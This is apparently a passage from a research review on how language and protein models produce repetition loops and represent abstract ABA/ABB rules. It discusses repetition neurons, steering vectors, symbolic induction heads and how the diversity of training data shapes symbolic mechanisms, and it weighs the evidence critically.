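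Hiraoka and Inui earlier compared which layers contain repetition neurons and which contain induction heads. The layers with the most repetition neurons partly matched those with the most induction heads in Gemma-2B, but not clearly in Pythia or Llama. In all three models, some peaks in the number of repetition neurons matched peaks in the number of "self-finding" heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token instead of the token that followed each copy. Being in the same layer is weak evidence that the neurons and heads are connected. Ablating the heads and measuring whether the neurons become less active would be a more direct test.

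The late neurons also affect tasks that have little to do with loops. Switching them off during translation into English lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, by 3.6 to 12 points. Switching off the middle neurons lowered BLEU by less than one point and still reduced looping, which makes them the better target for preventing loops. However, the model could still label *XHXH* without the middle neurons. Because that task requires detecting repetition, this result counts against the idea that they are the main detectors.

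### Features that cause loops

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that cause repetition loops, rather than units that are active during them. They used publicly available autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They narrowed the search to two layers per model by measuring which layers contributed most to predicting another *Jack* after a run of them. Then they amplified one feature at a time, by adding its direction to the residual stream, and had the model answer questions. If the answers were repetitive enough, they called the feature a repetition feature.

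Their repeat score is roughly the share of words in a text that occur more than once, and the threshold was 0.4. By this measure *the cat sat on the mat* scores 0.33, because two of its six words are *the*. A high score can therefore mean that a text loops or just that its vocabulary is small. The following scores are for questions that ask for a list, which are especially likely to produce repetition:

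| Model and layer | Unchanged | Repetition features up | Other features up | Repetition features down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Yao and colleagues put a feature in the first group if turning it up had made text repetitive and in the second if it hadn't, so much of the contrast in the middle columns follows from that sorting. The last column is more informative because they didn't select features by the effect of turning them down. Looping became less common on list questions, but scores hardly changed on ordinary factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove.

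The repetition features that appeared with more than one set of questions concerned names, time and mathematics. Names and dates are not repetitive in themselves, so a more likely explanation for the repetition is that a strong push towards names at every position makes the model choose the same few each time. Amplifying an ordinary feature related to political campaigns had a similar effect on a smaller scale, producing repeated references to *president*. The repetition features cause repetition but do not represent it. It is also uncertain whether the same features would appear in a newly trained autoencoder.

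### Repetitive proteins

Protein models loop too, and the resulting proteins are often useless because they are unlikely to fold into a stable shape. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied ESM-3 and ProtGPT2, which generates a protein one token at a time. ESM-3 tends to produce long runs of one amino acid, such as AAAAAA, while ProtGPT2 is more prone to short cycles such as AGAGAG. The amino acid alanine made up more than 40% of what ESM-3 generated. Pomerants and colleagues tested a different behaviour in ESM-3, which was recognising a repeat in a sequence they supplied.

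Zhang and colleagues wanted a direction in activation space that separates repetitive from varied proteins. Repetitive proteins usually fold badly as well, so a simple comparison would mix up the two properties. They therefore chose 100 varied and 100 repetitive proteins for which AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, gave similar confidence scores. Then they subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's and added the result to the model's hidden states during generation:

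$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{varied}} - \bar{h}_{\text{repetitive}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, ESM-3's variety score rose from 0.42 to about 0.64, and the predicted quality of the folds improved slightly. For comparison, the researchers switched off the individual units whose activity correlated most strongly with variety. In ESM-3 this raised the variety score to 0.55 with proteins from one database but only to 0.45 with the other two, and in ProtGPT2 it made almost no difference.

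The contrast suggests that the signal is spread over many units. This doesn't directly contradict Hiraoka and Inui, who studied feed-forward neurons, because a "unit" here is one dimension of the hidden state. The comparison may also slightly understate the units' effect on repetition. Zhang and colleagues picked the units with the strongest correlations in either direction, so they may have switched off some that promote variety along with those that promote repetition.

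The direction $v$ may represent something other than repetition. Matching the groups by AlphaFold's confidence is a serious attempt to rule out the degraded-state explanation, and the studies of text lack this kind of control. But the varied proteins came from nature and the repetitive ones from the models, so $v$ also separates natural from generated sequences. That could be why the folds improved even though the two groups had similar confidence scores. Matching also made little difference in a further test on ESM-3, where groups chosen at random from natural and generated proteins raised the variety score to 0.62, compared with 0.64 for matched groups. Low information remains a possible explanation too, because a protein counts as repetitive in this study if it has a low variety score, which is based on how many different amino acids and short fragments it contains.

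Varying $\alpha$ gave the most useful result for interpreting all these experiments. The direction is meant to make ESM-3's proteins less repetitive, and it did up to about $\alpha = 1.5$. At $\alpha = 5$, the variety score was 0.34, lower than with no intervention, and at $\alpha = 20$ it was 0.14. A strong enough push therefore makes the model repeat itself even when the push is away from repetition. Random neurons had a similar effect in Hiraoka and Inui's models. Producing a loop by turning up a neuron or feature is thus weak evidence that it represents repetition, and this applies to both repetition neurons and the features that Yao and colleagues found. Reducing loops without harming other output is stronger evidence, because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

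### Requested and spontaneous repetition

All of this assumes that a model always produces repetition in the same way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that a model falls into with loops that a prompt sets up. They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B and gave it the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, the model fell into a loop 82% of the time, which they called natural repetition. They then put each repeated phrase into a new prompt twice, with nothing else. The doubled phrase works as an implicit request to copy, and the model continued it every time. Both prompts lead to the same output, so any difference inside the model must come from how it produces that output.

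In natural repetition, the model assigned high probability to the phrase from the first time it wrote it, whereas in requested repetition the probability was low on the first copy and rose sharply once the phrase had repeated. After several cycles, it was high in both conditions. Some of the initial difference comes from the experiment's design. Greedy decoding produced the natural loop by choosing the most likely token at each step, while the first copy in a requested loop is a fragment with no context to make it likely.

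Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each attention head's output favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, favoured continuation in both natural and requested loops. A head in layer 8 favoured continuing natural loops but breaking requested ones, and one in layer 10 was important only for requested loops. Most heads gave some support to natural loops. In requested loops, a few heads gave strong support, most gave hardly any, and some increasingly favoured breaking the loop.

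The two kinds of loop also differed when the model sampled its next token at random from the most likely candidates. If the prompt already contained several copies of the phrase, requested loops usually continued with the same words, while natural loops more often switched to repeating something else.

Mahaut and Franzon conclude that different mechanisms can sustain the same repetitive output. Their evidence supports a difference, but it doesn't show that the model needs different heads for each kind of loop, because they didn't ablate any heads. A natural prompt also contains text about some topic, which many heads can use to make a phrase on that topic more likely. The difference may therefore come more from how the phrase first becomes likely than from how the model repeats it. In Pythia-70M, the two conditions looked more alike and relied on the same two heads. Pythia-6.9B resembled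 the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but Mahaut and Franzon ran it at lower numerical precision and consider those results less certain.

The two shared heads are the best evidence in these studies against predictability as an explanation. In natural repetition, the model was already confident while it wrote the phrase for the first time, but these heads contributed little to the loop until the second cycle, when their contribution rose abruptly. If they had been responding to the model's confidence, their contribution would have risen earlier. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts for other reasons and activates the copying mechanism once the text contains enough repetition to copy.

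This would explain why neurons that Hiraoka and Inui found in spontaneous loops also affect repeated patterns supplied by a researcher, since both kinds of repetition would end up using the same copying mechanism. But Mahaut and Franzon measured attention heads rather than neurons, and heads that promote the next token in a loop may just be copying it. The same texts could be used to test whether a neuron tracks predictability or repetition. A neuron that tracks predictability should be active the first time the model writes the phrase in a natural loop, while one that tracks repetition should become active only when the phrase recurs.

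## Representing sameness apart from the tokens

To continue *ga na ga, li ti* with *li*, a model needs to represent that the first and third items of the first group match, in a form that also applies to *li* and *ti*. A neuron that becomes active whenever text repeats would not be enough, because nothing in the second group has repeated yet and the model has to work out which of the two items should.

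### Rules that word statistics cannot solve

The third item is the same as the first under an ABA rule and the same as the second under an ABB rule. A and B are roles filled by whichever tokens come first and second, so *ga ti ga* and *wo fe wo* both follow the ABA rule even though they share no syllables.

The rules come from the infant study that Marcus and his colleagues published in 1999, which had three experiments with 16 infants each. The first was the test with new words described earlier, in which 15 of the 16 infants looked longer during the unfamiliar pattern. The average looking times were 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds for the familiar one. The infants could not have used word statistics to tell the patterns apart, because they had never heard one test word follow another in either pattern. The other two experiments ruled out other explanations.

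The infants in the first experiment might have learned a sequence of sounds, such as a voiced consonant, an unvoiced one and another voiced one. The second experiment used words that removed this clue and got much the same result. The infants could also have noticed only that ABB sentences contain an immediate repetition and ABA sentences don't, so the third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one. All 16 infants looked longer during the unfamiliar pattern.

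*Artificial grammar learning by infants*, a reply to the study, argues that a perceptual explanation of this ability is simpler than one based on algebraic rules, and supports the argument with neural-network simulations. The ability is not specific to speech, since Saffran, Pollak and colleagues (2006) found in *Dog is a dog is a dog* that infants of the same age also generalise these patterns when the items are pictures of dogs and cats.

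### One prompt and three kinds of head

Yang and colleagues gave the same rules to language models, using tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A typical prompt has two finished examples and one unfinished one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The rule is ABA, so the next token should be *ks*. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 (Llama3-70B) answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

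Counting word pairs within the prompt gives the wrong answer here. The last token is a caret, and the five earlier carets came before *ilege*, *iac*, *yi*, *ptest* and *ixe*. An idealised token induction head would divide its attention among those five tokens, which include the wrong answer, *ixe*, but not the right one, *ks*. Counting longer runs doesn't help either, because the sequence of *ixe* and then a caret has not appeared before.

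Yang and colleagues propose that Llama3-70B solves the prompt in three steps:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, assign roles. At the second *iac*, such a head compares the current token with the earlier items of the example and finds that it matches the first. An ordinary copying head would then pass on the identity of a token. This head's value carries only the place of the matching item, so what it adds to the residual stream amounts to "same as the first item", which is role A. In an ABB example it would match the second item and write role B.
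2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, predict the next role. At the final caret they attend to the third item of each finished example and collect the roles stored there. Both are A, so the prediction is A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the role back into a token. They look for the item in the unfinished example that fills role A, find *ks*, and raise its probability.

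In the first step, the dot product of query and key tests whether two tokens are the same, as in token induction, but here the head also outputs the result of the test. That result is close to the state that a sceptic about induction heads wants to see.

The third step works only if the model has bound role A to *ks*. Yang and colleagues assume that it does so by adding a vector for the role to the stream at the token's position. They base this assumption on earlier research into how models link entities with their attributes.

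A transformer can carry out a scheme of this general sort. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky et al. (2025) wrote symbolic programs and compiled them into a new type of transformer. Their main case was an abstract template-filling task whose symbols have no meaning. They note that their work concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Yang and colleagues took the idea for the first step from another purpose-built design, the "abstractor", whose attention passes on learned vectors that are independent of the input tokens. Since both designs were purpose-built, Yang and colleagues had to show that an ordinary model had learned something similar on its own.

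### Separating the role from the token

Their main experiment uses activation patching between two prompts in which the same tokens fill different roles:

| | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | *iac ilege iac* | *ptest yi ptest* | *ks ixe* | *ks* |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | *ilege iac iac* | *yi ptest ptest* | *ixe ks* | *ks* |

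The two prompts have the same answer, and the third item of each finished example is the same token in both, but it has role A in Prompt 1 and role B in Prompt 2. The researchers save a head's output at *iac* and *ptest*, the third items of Prompt 2, and patch it into the same positions in Prompt 1. If the output contains only the token, nothing should change. If it contains the role, the model should now continue Prompt 1 as if it were an ABB prompt, with *ixe*. Because *ixe* isn't the right answer to either prompt, the patch can't cause this by carrying over an answer.

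Let $y$ be the original answer (*ks*), $y^*$ the answer predicted after the patch (*ixe*), $\ell$ the logits before the patch and $\ell^*$ the logits after it. The score is

$$s = \big[\ell^*(y^*) - \ell^*(y)\big] - \big[\ell(y^*) - \ell(y)\big]$$

In a made-up example, the logits start at 14 for *ks* and 11 for *ixe*, and the patch changes them to 12 and 13. Then $s = 1 - (-3) = 4$, and the model's answer changes from *ks* to *ixe*. The researchers used 100 prompts for each direction of patching, ABB into ABA and the reverse, and averaged the results. Averaging over both directions cancels the effect of a head that always favours the first item of the unfinished example, or always the second.

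To find symbolic induction heads, the researchers made the same patch at the final caret. For retrieval heads, they changed the second prompt so that it followed the same rule as the first but swapped the two tokens of the unfinished example. The right answers were then *ks* and *ixe*. If a head carries the answer itself, patching it should transfer *ixe*. They set a threshold for each kind of head by randomly swapping the "before" and "after" values 5,000 times, and kept only heads whose scores were too high to be chance.

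As the account predicts, role patches had an effect in early layers at the third item of each example and in middle layers at the final caret. Token patches had an effect in later layers at the final caret. Only a small minority of heads passed.

The effect of any one head is modest, though. The best symbol abstraction head scored roughly 0.5, which multiplies the odds of *ixe* against *ks* by about 1.6. The best symbolic induction heads scored around 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Such a shift needn't change the model's answer. Modest effects would be expected if several heads contribute to the answer, but they mean that the scores show the direction of a head's effect without establishing that the head determines the answer.

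### What the heads attend to and what they carry

Attention patterns provide a separate check, because the patching experiment didn't use them to choose the heads. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item mostly to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the third items of the finished examples, and retrieval heads attended from the same caret to *ks* or *ixe*, depending on the rule. The patterns for symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were sharper in the second example than in the first.

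To test whether the heads represent a token's role or the token itself, Yang and colleagues built four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, with every token appearing in both roles. They measured how similar a head's activations were for each pair of prompts. Then they correlated these similarities with two ideal patterns, one in which activations are alike whenever the role is the same and another in which they are alike whenever the token is the same.

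| Kind of head | Part of the head | Match with role pattern | Match with token pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Queries | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| | Values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | Output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Values | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| | Output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| | Values | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| | Output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The table, read from top to bottom, fits the proposal well. The first step compares token identities and outputs roles, the roles pass through the second step, and tokens return at the third.

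The middle step is less like ordinary induction than its name suggests. A token induction head matches on the previous token, so its symbolic counterpart should match on the previous role. ABA and ABB prompts can't distinguish this from matching on an item's place in the example, so the researchers tried longer rules that can (AABA, ABCB and ABCC). The heads' queries and keys correlated with place at 0.63 and 0.73, but with the previous role at only 0.33 and 0.29. The heads seem to attend to the same place in earlier examples and retrieve the role there.

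Yang and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads by ablating them (switching them off) one after another, starting with the highest scores, and measuring the probability of the right answer. For each kind of head, it fell rapidly to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, or heads picked at random, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much. The low-scoring heads are a fairly weak control, since a head may score low because it does little of anything. The random heads are a better control, and they led to the same conclusion. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads are specific to the rule task, because the researchers measured performance only on that task.

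### Function vectors

Several earlier results involved function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) defines a function vector by the way one extracts it:

1. Collect prompts with worked examples of a task $t$, such as translating words into French, and average the output of each attention head $h$ at the last position. Call this average $\bar a_h^{\,t}$.
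2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
3. In a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The mean of this rise over many prompts is the head's average indirect effect.
4. Take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects and add up their averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

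Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream makes models such as GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, perform the task even on an unrelated prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure from worked examples to other kinds of task prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) introduces another way to choose the heads, based on how far a head's output for a task deviates from a predicted average, which avoids searching through patches.

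Yang and colleagues computed the average indirect effect of every head in Llama3-70B and compared it with the head's symbolic induction score. The correlation was 0.86 (0.82 in the first version of their paper), and they conclude that the two measures identify essentially the same heads. When they measured the effect at the third item of each example instead of the final caret, it correlated with the symbol abstraction score (0.47) and hardly at all with the symbolic induction score (0.06). They interpret this to mean that abstraction heads compute a function vector for each example and symbolic induction heads combine these vectors.

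The figure of 0.86 is less surprising given that Yang and colleagues computed the indirect effects on ABA and ABB prompts, so both measures rank heads by the effect of patching the same position in the same task. Yin and Steinhardt instead averaged their scores over 37 natural-language tasks. A head could matter a great deal for ABA but contribute little to function vectors for translation.

The link with function vectors also raises a problem for the claim that these heads predict a *role*, because a function vector encodes which task the model should do. With only two rules, the next role is A in every ABA prompt and B in every ABB prompt, so patching at the final caret can't show whether a head encodes the next item's role or the prompt's rule. Longer rules such as AABA and ABBA could separate the two. Both end in A, so a head's outputs should be similar for both rules if it encodes the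 role, but not if it encodes the rule.

Ordinary induction heads seem to play little part in symbolic induction. Across all heads, the prefix-matching score correlated with the symbolic induction score at only 0.11 (0.13 in the paper's first version). Yang and colleagues conclude that separate sets of heads implement the two mechanisms. This conclusion and the high induction scores of Yin and Steinhardt's strongest function-vector heads can both hold if function-vector heads do a little literal matching and the strongest induction heads are different heads. Those scores were high only relative to other heads, and most of the 5,120 heads in Llama3-70B presumably do almost no prefix matching, so a head can outrank them with a low score.

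### How free of the tokens the roles are

The roles are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of symbol abstraction heads also correlate with the token pattern, at 0.24 in the table. Two prompts with the same third token produce somewhat more similar outputs even when that token plays a different role in each. Yang and colleagues report this and leave open whether the model implements symbolic processing exactly or only approximates it. They point out that human reasoning also depends on content, so people may use approximate symbols too.

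An attention head's output can mix role and token and still contain a part that encodes only the role. To look for such a part, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish ABA from ABB and tested it on prompts made of entirely different tokens. A probe that had memorised tokens would have failed this test, but this one was right 98.6% of the time on the outputs of symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% on those of symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that Llama3-70B has a state that depends on which items match, is largely independent of what the items are, and affects the answer.

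It's harder to say exactly what the state represents. The infants in the first two experiments could have told ABA from ABB by noticing whether two identical words were next to each other. The probe might likewise be detecting "the repeat is immediate" or "the match is two tokens back, not four", and either would transfer perfectly to new tokens. Comparing ABB with AAB, as the third infant experiment did, should avoid this problem.

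More importantly, both rules contain a repeat, so the state distinguishes one match from another, and the design never compares a match with no match. Adding ABC examples, in which all three items differ, would show whether some part of the state represents sameness regardless of where the match is. One could then check whether that part is also active when a model copies a random string or falls into a loop. If it isn't, the model may record matches inside short patterns without having any general representation of repetition.

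### Other models, other tasks and the sceptics

The first version of the study covered only Llama3-70B. The extended version, from June 2025, adds 12 more open-weight models. With ten examples in the prompt, the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models (2 to 72 billion parameters) were almost always right, and all of them had significant heads of each kind, in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had a few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

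Yang and colleagues take this as further support for a link between the mechanism and the ability. The evidence is suggestive, but GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many ways. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, close to the 2 billion of the smallest Gemma-2. Some heads in the GPT-2 models also passed the tests for the second and third kinds of head, so passing those tests is not enough to show that a model uses the complete three-step process.

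The researchers also tested Llama3-70B on two harder tasks. In one, the model had to continue letter strings such as *[i j k] [i j l]*, where the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet, or the reverse, where the first letter moves one place back. In the other, it had to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms. They found the same three stages in both tasks, but often in different attention heads. Symbol abstraction scores for the ABA and ABB rules correlated at only 0.20 with those for letter strings and 0.08 with those for word pairs. Within the word task, the symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so heads that scored high for one relation tended to score low for the other. Llama3-70B appears to repeat the same strategy with different heads rather than use a single general-purpose symbol processor.

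Part of this account also holds for models trained only on such patterns. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and use it to produce correct output. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained a transformer with GPT-2 Small's architecture from scratch on ABA and ABB prompts. They found three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer. These heads had the expected attention patterns, and their outputs depended on the rule rather than the tokens.

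But their model had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. It stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces of the residual stream. Under one of the two rules, it then gradually rotated those subspaces over several layers, so that the right token ended up in the part of the stream that determines the output. So the first step looks more robust than the other two. However, Webb worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. Each prompt for the small model also contained just one finished example, so the model had nothing to combine across examples.

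Both studies respond to researchers who doubt that language models reason abstractly. McCoy and colleagues argue that training models to predict the next word shapes what they can do. Lewis and Mitchell question how robust the models' analogical reasoning is. Li and Webb cite these two papers in describing a debate over whether models succeed through structured abstraction or surface statistics.

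The evidence from Llama3-70B is consistent with a model having the mechanism but failing to use it reliably. Yang and colleagues analysed only correctly answered prompts for the attention patterns and both of the harder tasks, so those results show how the model succeeds, not how often. It got 18% of the backward letter strings and 23% of the synonyms wrong. When Yang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on the ABA and ABB prompts, the outputs of symbolic induction heads matched the role pattern at 0.63 when the model was right and 0.49 when it was wrong. The difference was smaller for symbol abstraction heads, at 0.52 against 0.47. Some of the failures may therefore happen after the model has registered which items match, as it combines the examples into a prediction.

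## When training produces the rule instead of token statistics

Yang and colleagues studied Llama3-70B after it had been trained, so their experiments couldn't show what in its training had produced its symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb trained small models from scratch on the same two rules and varied the training data. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two tokens of another, with no separators. After *ga na ga li ti* the right answer is *li* (ABA), and after *ga na na li ti* it is *ti* (ABB).

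A model can get these right without representing sameness. With a small vocabulary, it could memorise that *ga na ga* calls for the first of the last two tokens and *ga na na* for the second, and do the same for every other pair of syllables. If *ga* always plays role A in training, the model could use only the third token. These shortcuts give the same answers as the rule on familiar prompts, so accuracy on those prompts can't distinguish between them.

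### Swapping the roles

The third token is where ABA and ABB examples differ. For each layer $\ell$, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gives a role vector $\hat e_{A,\ell}$, and over 1,000 ABB prompts, which gives $\hat e_{B,\ell}$. Both sets of prompts use the same tokens, so the difference between the averages should contain the role and little else. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the vector $z_{3,\ell}$ at the third token in every layer at once:

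$$z_{3,\ell} \;\leftarrow\; z_{3,\ell} - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}$$

For an ABB prompt, they made the opposite change.

If the vector at the second *ga* in *ga na ga li ti* is $t(\textit{ga}) + r_A$, the sum of a token part and a role part, then the swap turns it into $t(\textit{ga}) + r_B$. The vector still encodes the token *ga*, but the model should now treat the example as ABB and answer *ti* instead of *li*. If the model had instead memorised each example separately, there would be no shared $r_A$ to replace, and adding an average difference would probably not produce *ti*.

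The flip rate is the share of $N$ test prompts on which the swap produces the other rule's answer:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,\text{answer after swap}_i = \text{answer under the other rule}_i\,\right]$$

Li and Webb used 400 test prompts. A high flip rate is good evidence for a role that is shared across tokens and affects the answer. A low flip rate is weaker evidence against such a role, because a model could compare the tokens at a later position, which the swap doesn't change.

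### Four kinds of diversity

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways.

| What they varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

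The result for training examples is the least surprising. Models trained on 200 examples fitted them but failed on new prompts, so their accuracy already showed that they hadn't learned the rule.

The models with small vocabularies are more interesting because they did answer new prompts correctly. A rough count suggests how. With 50 tokens, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to choose A and B in the finished example, and two rules, so only 4,900 different finished examples can occur. The training set had two million prompts:

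| Vocabulary | Possible finished examples | Average appearances of each in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | close to 100% |
| 10,000 | about 200 million | 0.01 | close to 100% |

A "new" prompt in the smallest vocabulary therefore almost always contains a finished example that appeared hundreds of times in training. Memorising all of these examples would be enough for high accuracy. Li and Webb describe the early solution as based on first-order statistics, but single tokens carry no information about the rule here, so the model must have used combinations of tokens.

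The ten-rule examples are also longer and more varied than the two-rule examples, which may explain part of the rise from 5% to 95%. The ten patterns, such as ABABA, are five tokens long, and three of them have a third role.

Two of Li and Webb's flip rates are also hard to reconcile. Their training curves for tied tokens come from models with a vocabulary of 100. With no tokens tied, such a model should match the one in the vocabulary experiment, but the flip rate is 98% in one experiment and 5% in the other. They say they measured both when accuracy first reached 95%. The 98% may come from later in training, since the flip rate of these models eventually rises.

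Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved a related result for ordinary copying, where the competing habit uses position. A trigger token appears twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. If the stretch of filler before each trigger always has the same length $\ell$, the answer sits exactly in the middle of the sequence, and a model can reach 100% accuracy in training by looking there. Let $q_\ell$ be the probability of length $\ell$ in the training data. The outcome depends on the ratio

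$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

If $\ell$ is always 10, $R$ is 1. If every length from 10 to 19 is equally likely, $R$ falls to about 0.14. The model learns an induction head that works for any spacing when $R$ is below a threshold, but fails on some sequences with unequal stretches when $R$ is above a second threshold of similar size. Both thresholds shrink as the number of possible trigger tokens grows. The proof covers only one training step for each weight matrix, in a simplified one-layer model whose input already includes the previous token.

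### Equal accuracy, different rules

The experiment with tied tokens shows most clearly that high accuracy can occur whether or not a model has learned the rule. At every level of bias, the models were near-perfect on prompts that respected the ties. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had appeared only as A now appeared as B, and vice versa. This change should not affect a model that has learned the rule.

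Suppose *ga* and *li* were always A in training and *na* and *ti* were always B. A reversed ABA prompt is *na ga na ti li*, and the right answer is *ti*. A model that has learned "*na* in third place means ABB" will choose the last token, *li*. With a vocabulary of 100 and two rules, models failed the reversed test when every token had been tied to one role, A or B, in training, and passed when no tokens had been tied. With larger vocabularies, the models passed even when every token had been tied.

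That last result doesn't quite prove that those models compare tokens. A model could learn that *na* and *ti* belong to one class and *ga* and *li* to another, and then choose whichever of the last two tokens is in the same class as the third token. It would answer correctly, even on reversed prompts, without checking whether any two tokens are identical. Testing the model on tokens all from one class would show whether it relies on this method.

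Li and Webb measured the flip rate in this experiment on reversed prompts, which a model with the token habit already gets wrong, so the low flip rate and the low accuracy are not independent evidence. They presumably chose reversed prompts because on familiar prompts the averaged vectors would differ in token class as well as role, and swapping them could change the answer of a model that relies on classes.

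### The late switch

Models with 50 or 100 tokens acquired a high flip rate if training continued long after they had become accurate. With 50 tokens, the flip rate was 0% when accuracy levelled off and rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. Li and Webb compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later begins to generalise. Here, though, the model already generalised to new prompts before the flip rate rose, so the change could not be detected from its accuracy.

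A much smaller model, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the early phase. Its flip rate was 96% by the time it became accurate, though it took longer than the larger model to solve the task. Li and Webb think that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. This seems doubtful if that solution is a list of examples, because 4,900 yes-or-no facts should fit easily into half a million parameters. The small model may instead have learned the list more slowly than the rule.

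Heuristics learned early in training can also persist after a model learns the rule. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) followed a transformer as it learned to trace values through chains of variable assignments. The model gradually developed a systematic mechanism, but its early heuristics, which were tied to particular lines of the program, continued to influence it.

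Some earlier experiments found a switch in the opposite direction. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or find a matching character earlier in the sequence. To see which it did, they tested it on unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, where only finding a match would work.

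Raising the number of kinds of character from 100 to 1,600 made the models rely more on the sequence and less on memory, as did using more "bursty" sequences, in which the character to be labelled appears several times. But some models used the sequence at first and later moved towards memory. The difference from Li and Webb's result may be due to the training data. Some of Chan and colleagues' sequences contained no matching character, so a model could solve them only from memory, whereas none of Li and Webb's prompts requires a habit tied to particular tokens.

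Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main effects in a network with two attention layers and proposed that the network learns each of the two solutions at its own speed. Once the faster one brings the loss close to zero, little training signal remains for learning the slower one. More kinds of character slow memorisation, while more repeats within a sequence speed up the formation of an induction head. This explanation fits the early phase with small vocabularies, where there is little to memorise. It doesn't explain why Li and Webb's models changed after solving the task.

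A model can also learn both solutions. Chan and colleagues found that when a few kinds of character were very common and most were rare, the same model could memorise the common ones and use the sequence for the rest. This worked best when frequency was inversely proportional to rank, which is roughly how words are distributed in natural languages. A language model could therefore rely on token statistics for common words and apply a rule to rare ones, so a test on random tokens might overstate how often it uses the rule in ordinary text.

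### How much the architecture matters

Li and Webb also altered the transformer itself, with a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate stayed at 100% when queries, keys and values shared one matrix, and when each position had its own feed-forward weights. It fell to about 90% on average when a small network replaced the dot product in attention. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention and receives the vectors of all the tokens joined end to end. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to become accurate, twice as many as the transformer.

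Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. This conclusion is a little too strong. An MLP has no separate vector for the third token, so they applied the swap to its entire hidden state. The result shows a difference between the rules that is shared across tokens, but it doesn't show where or how the network detects the match, which they acknowledge is an open question.

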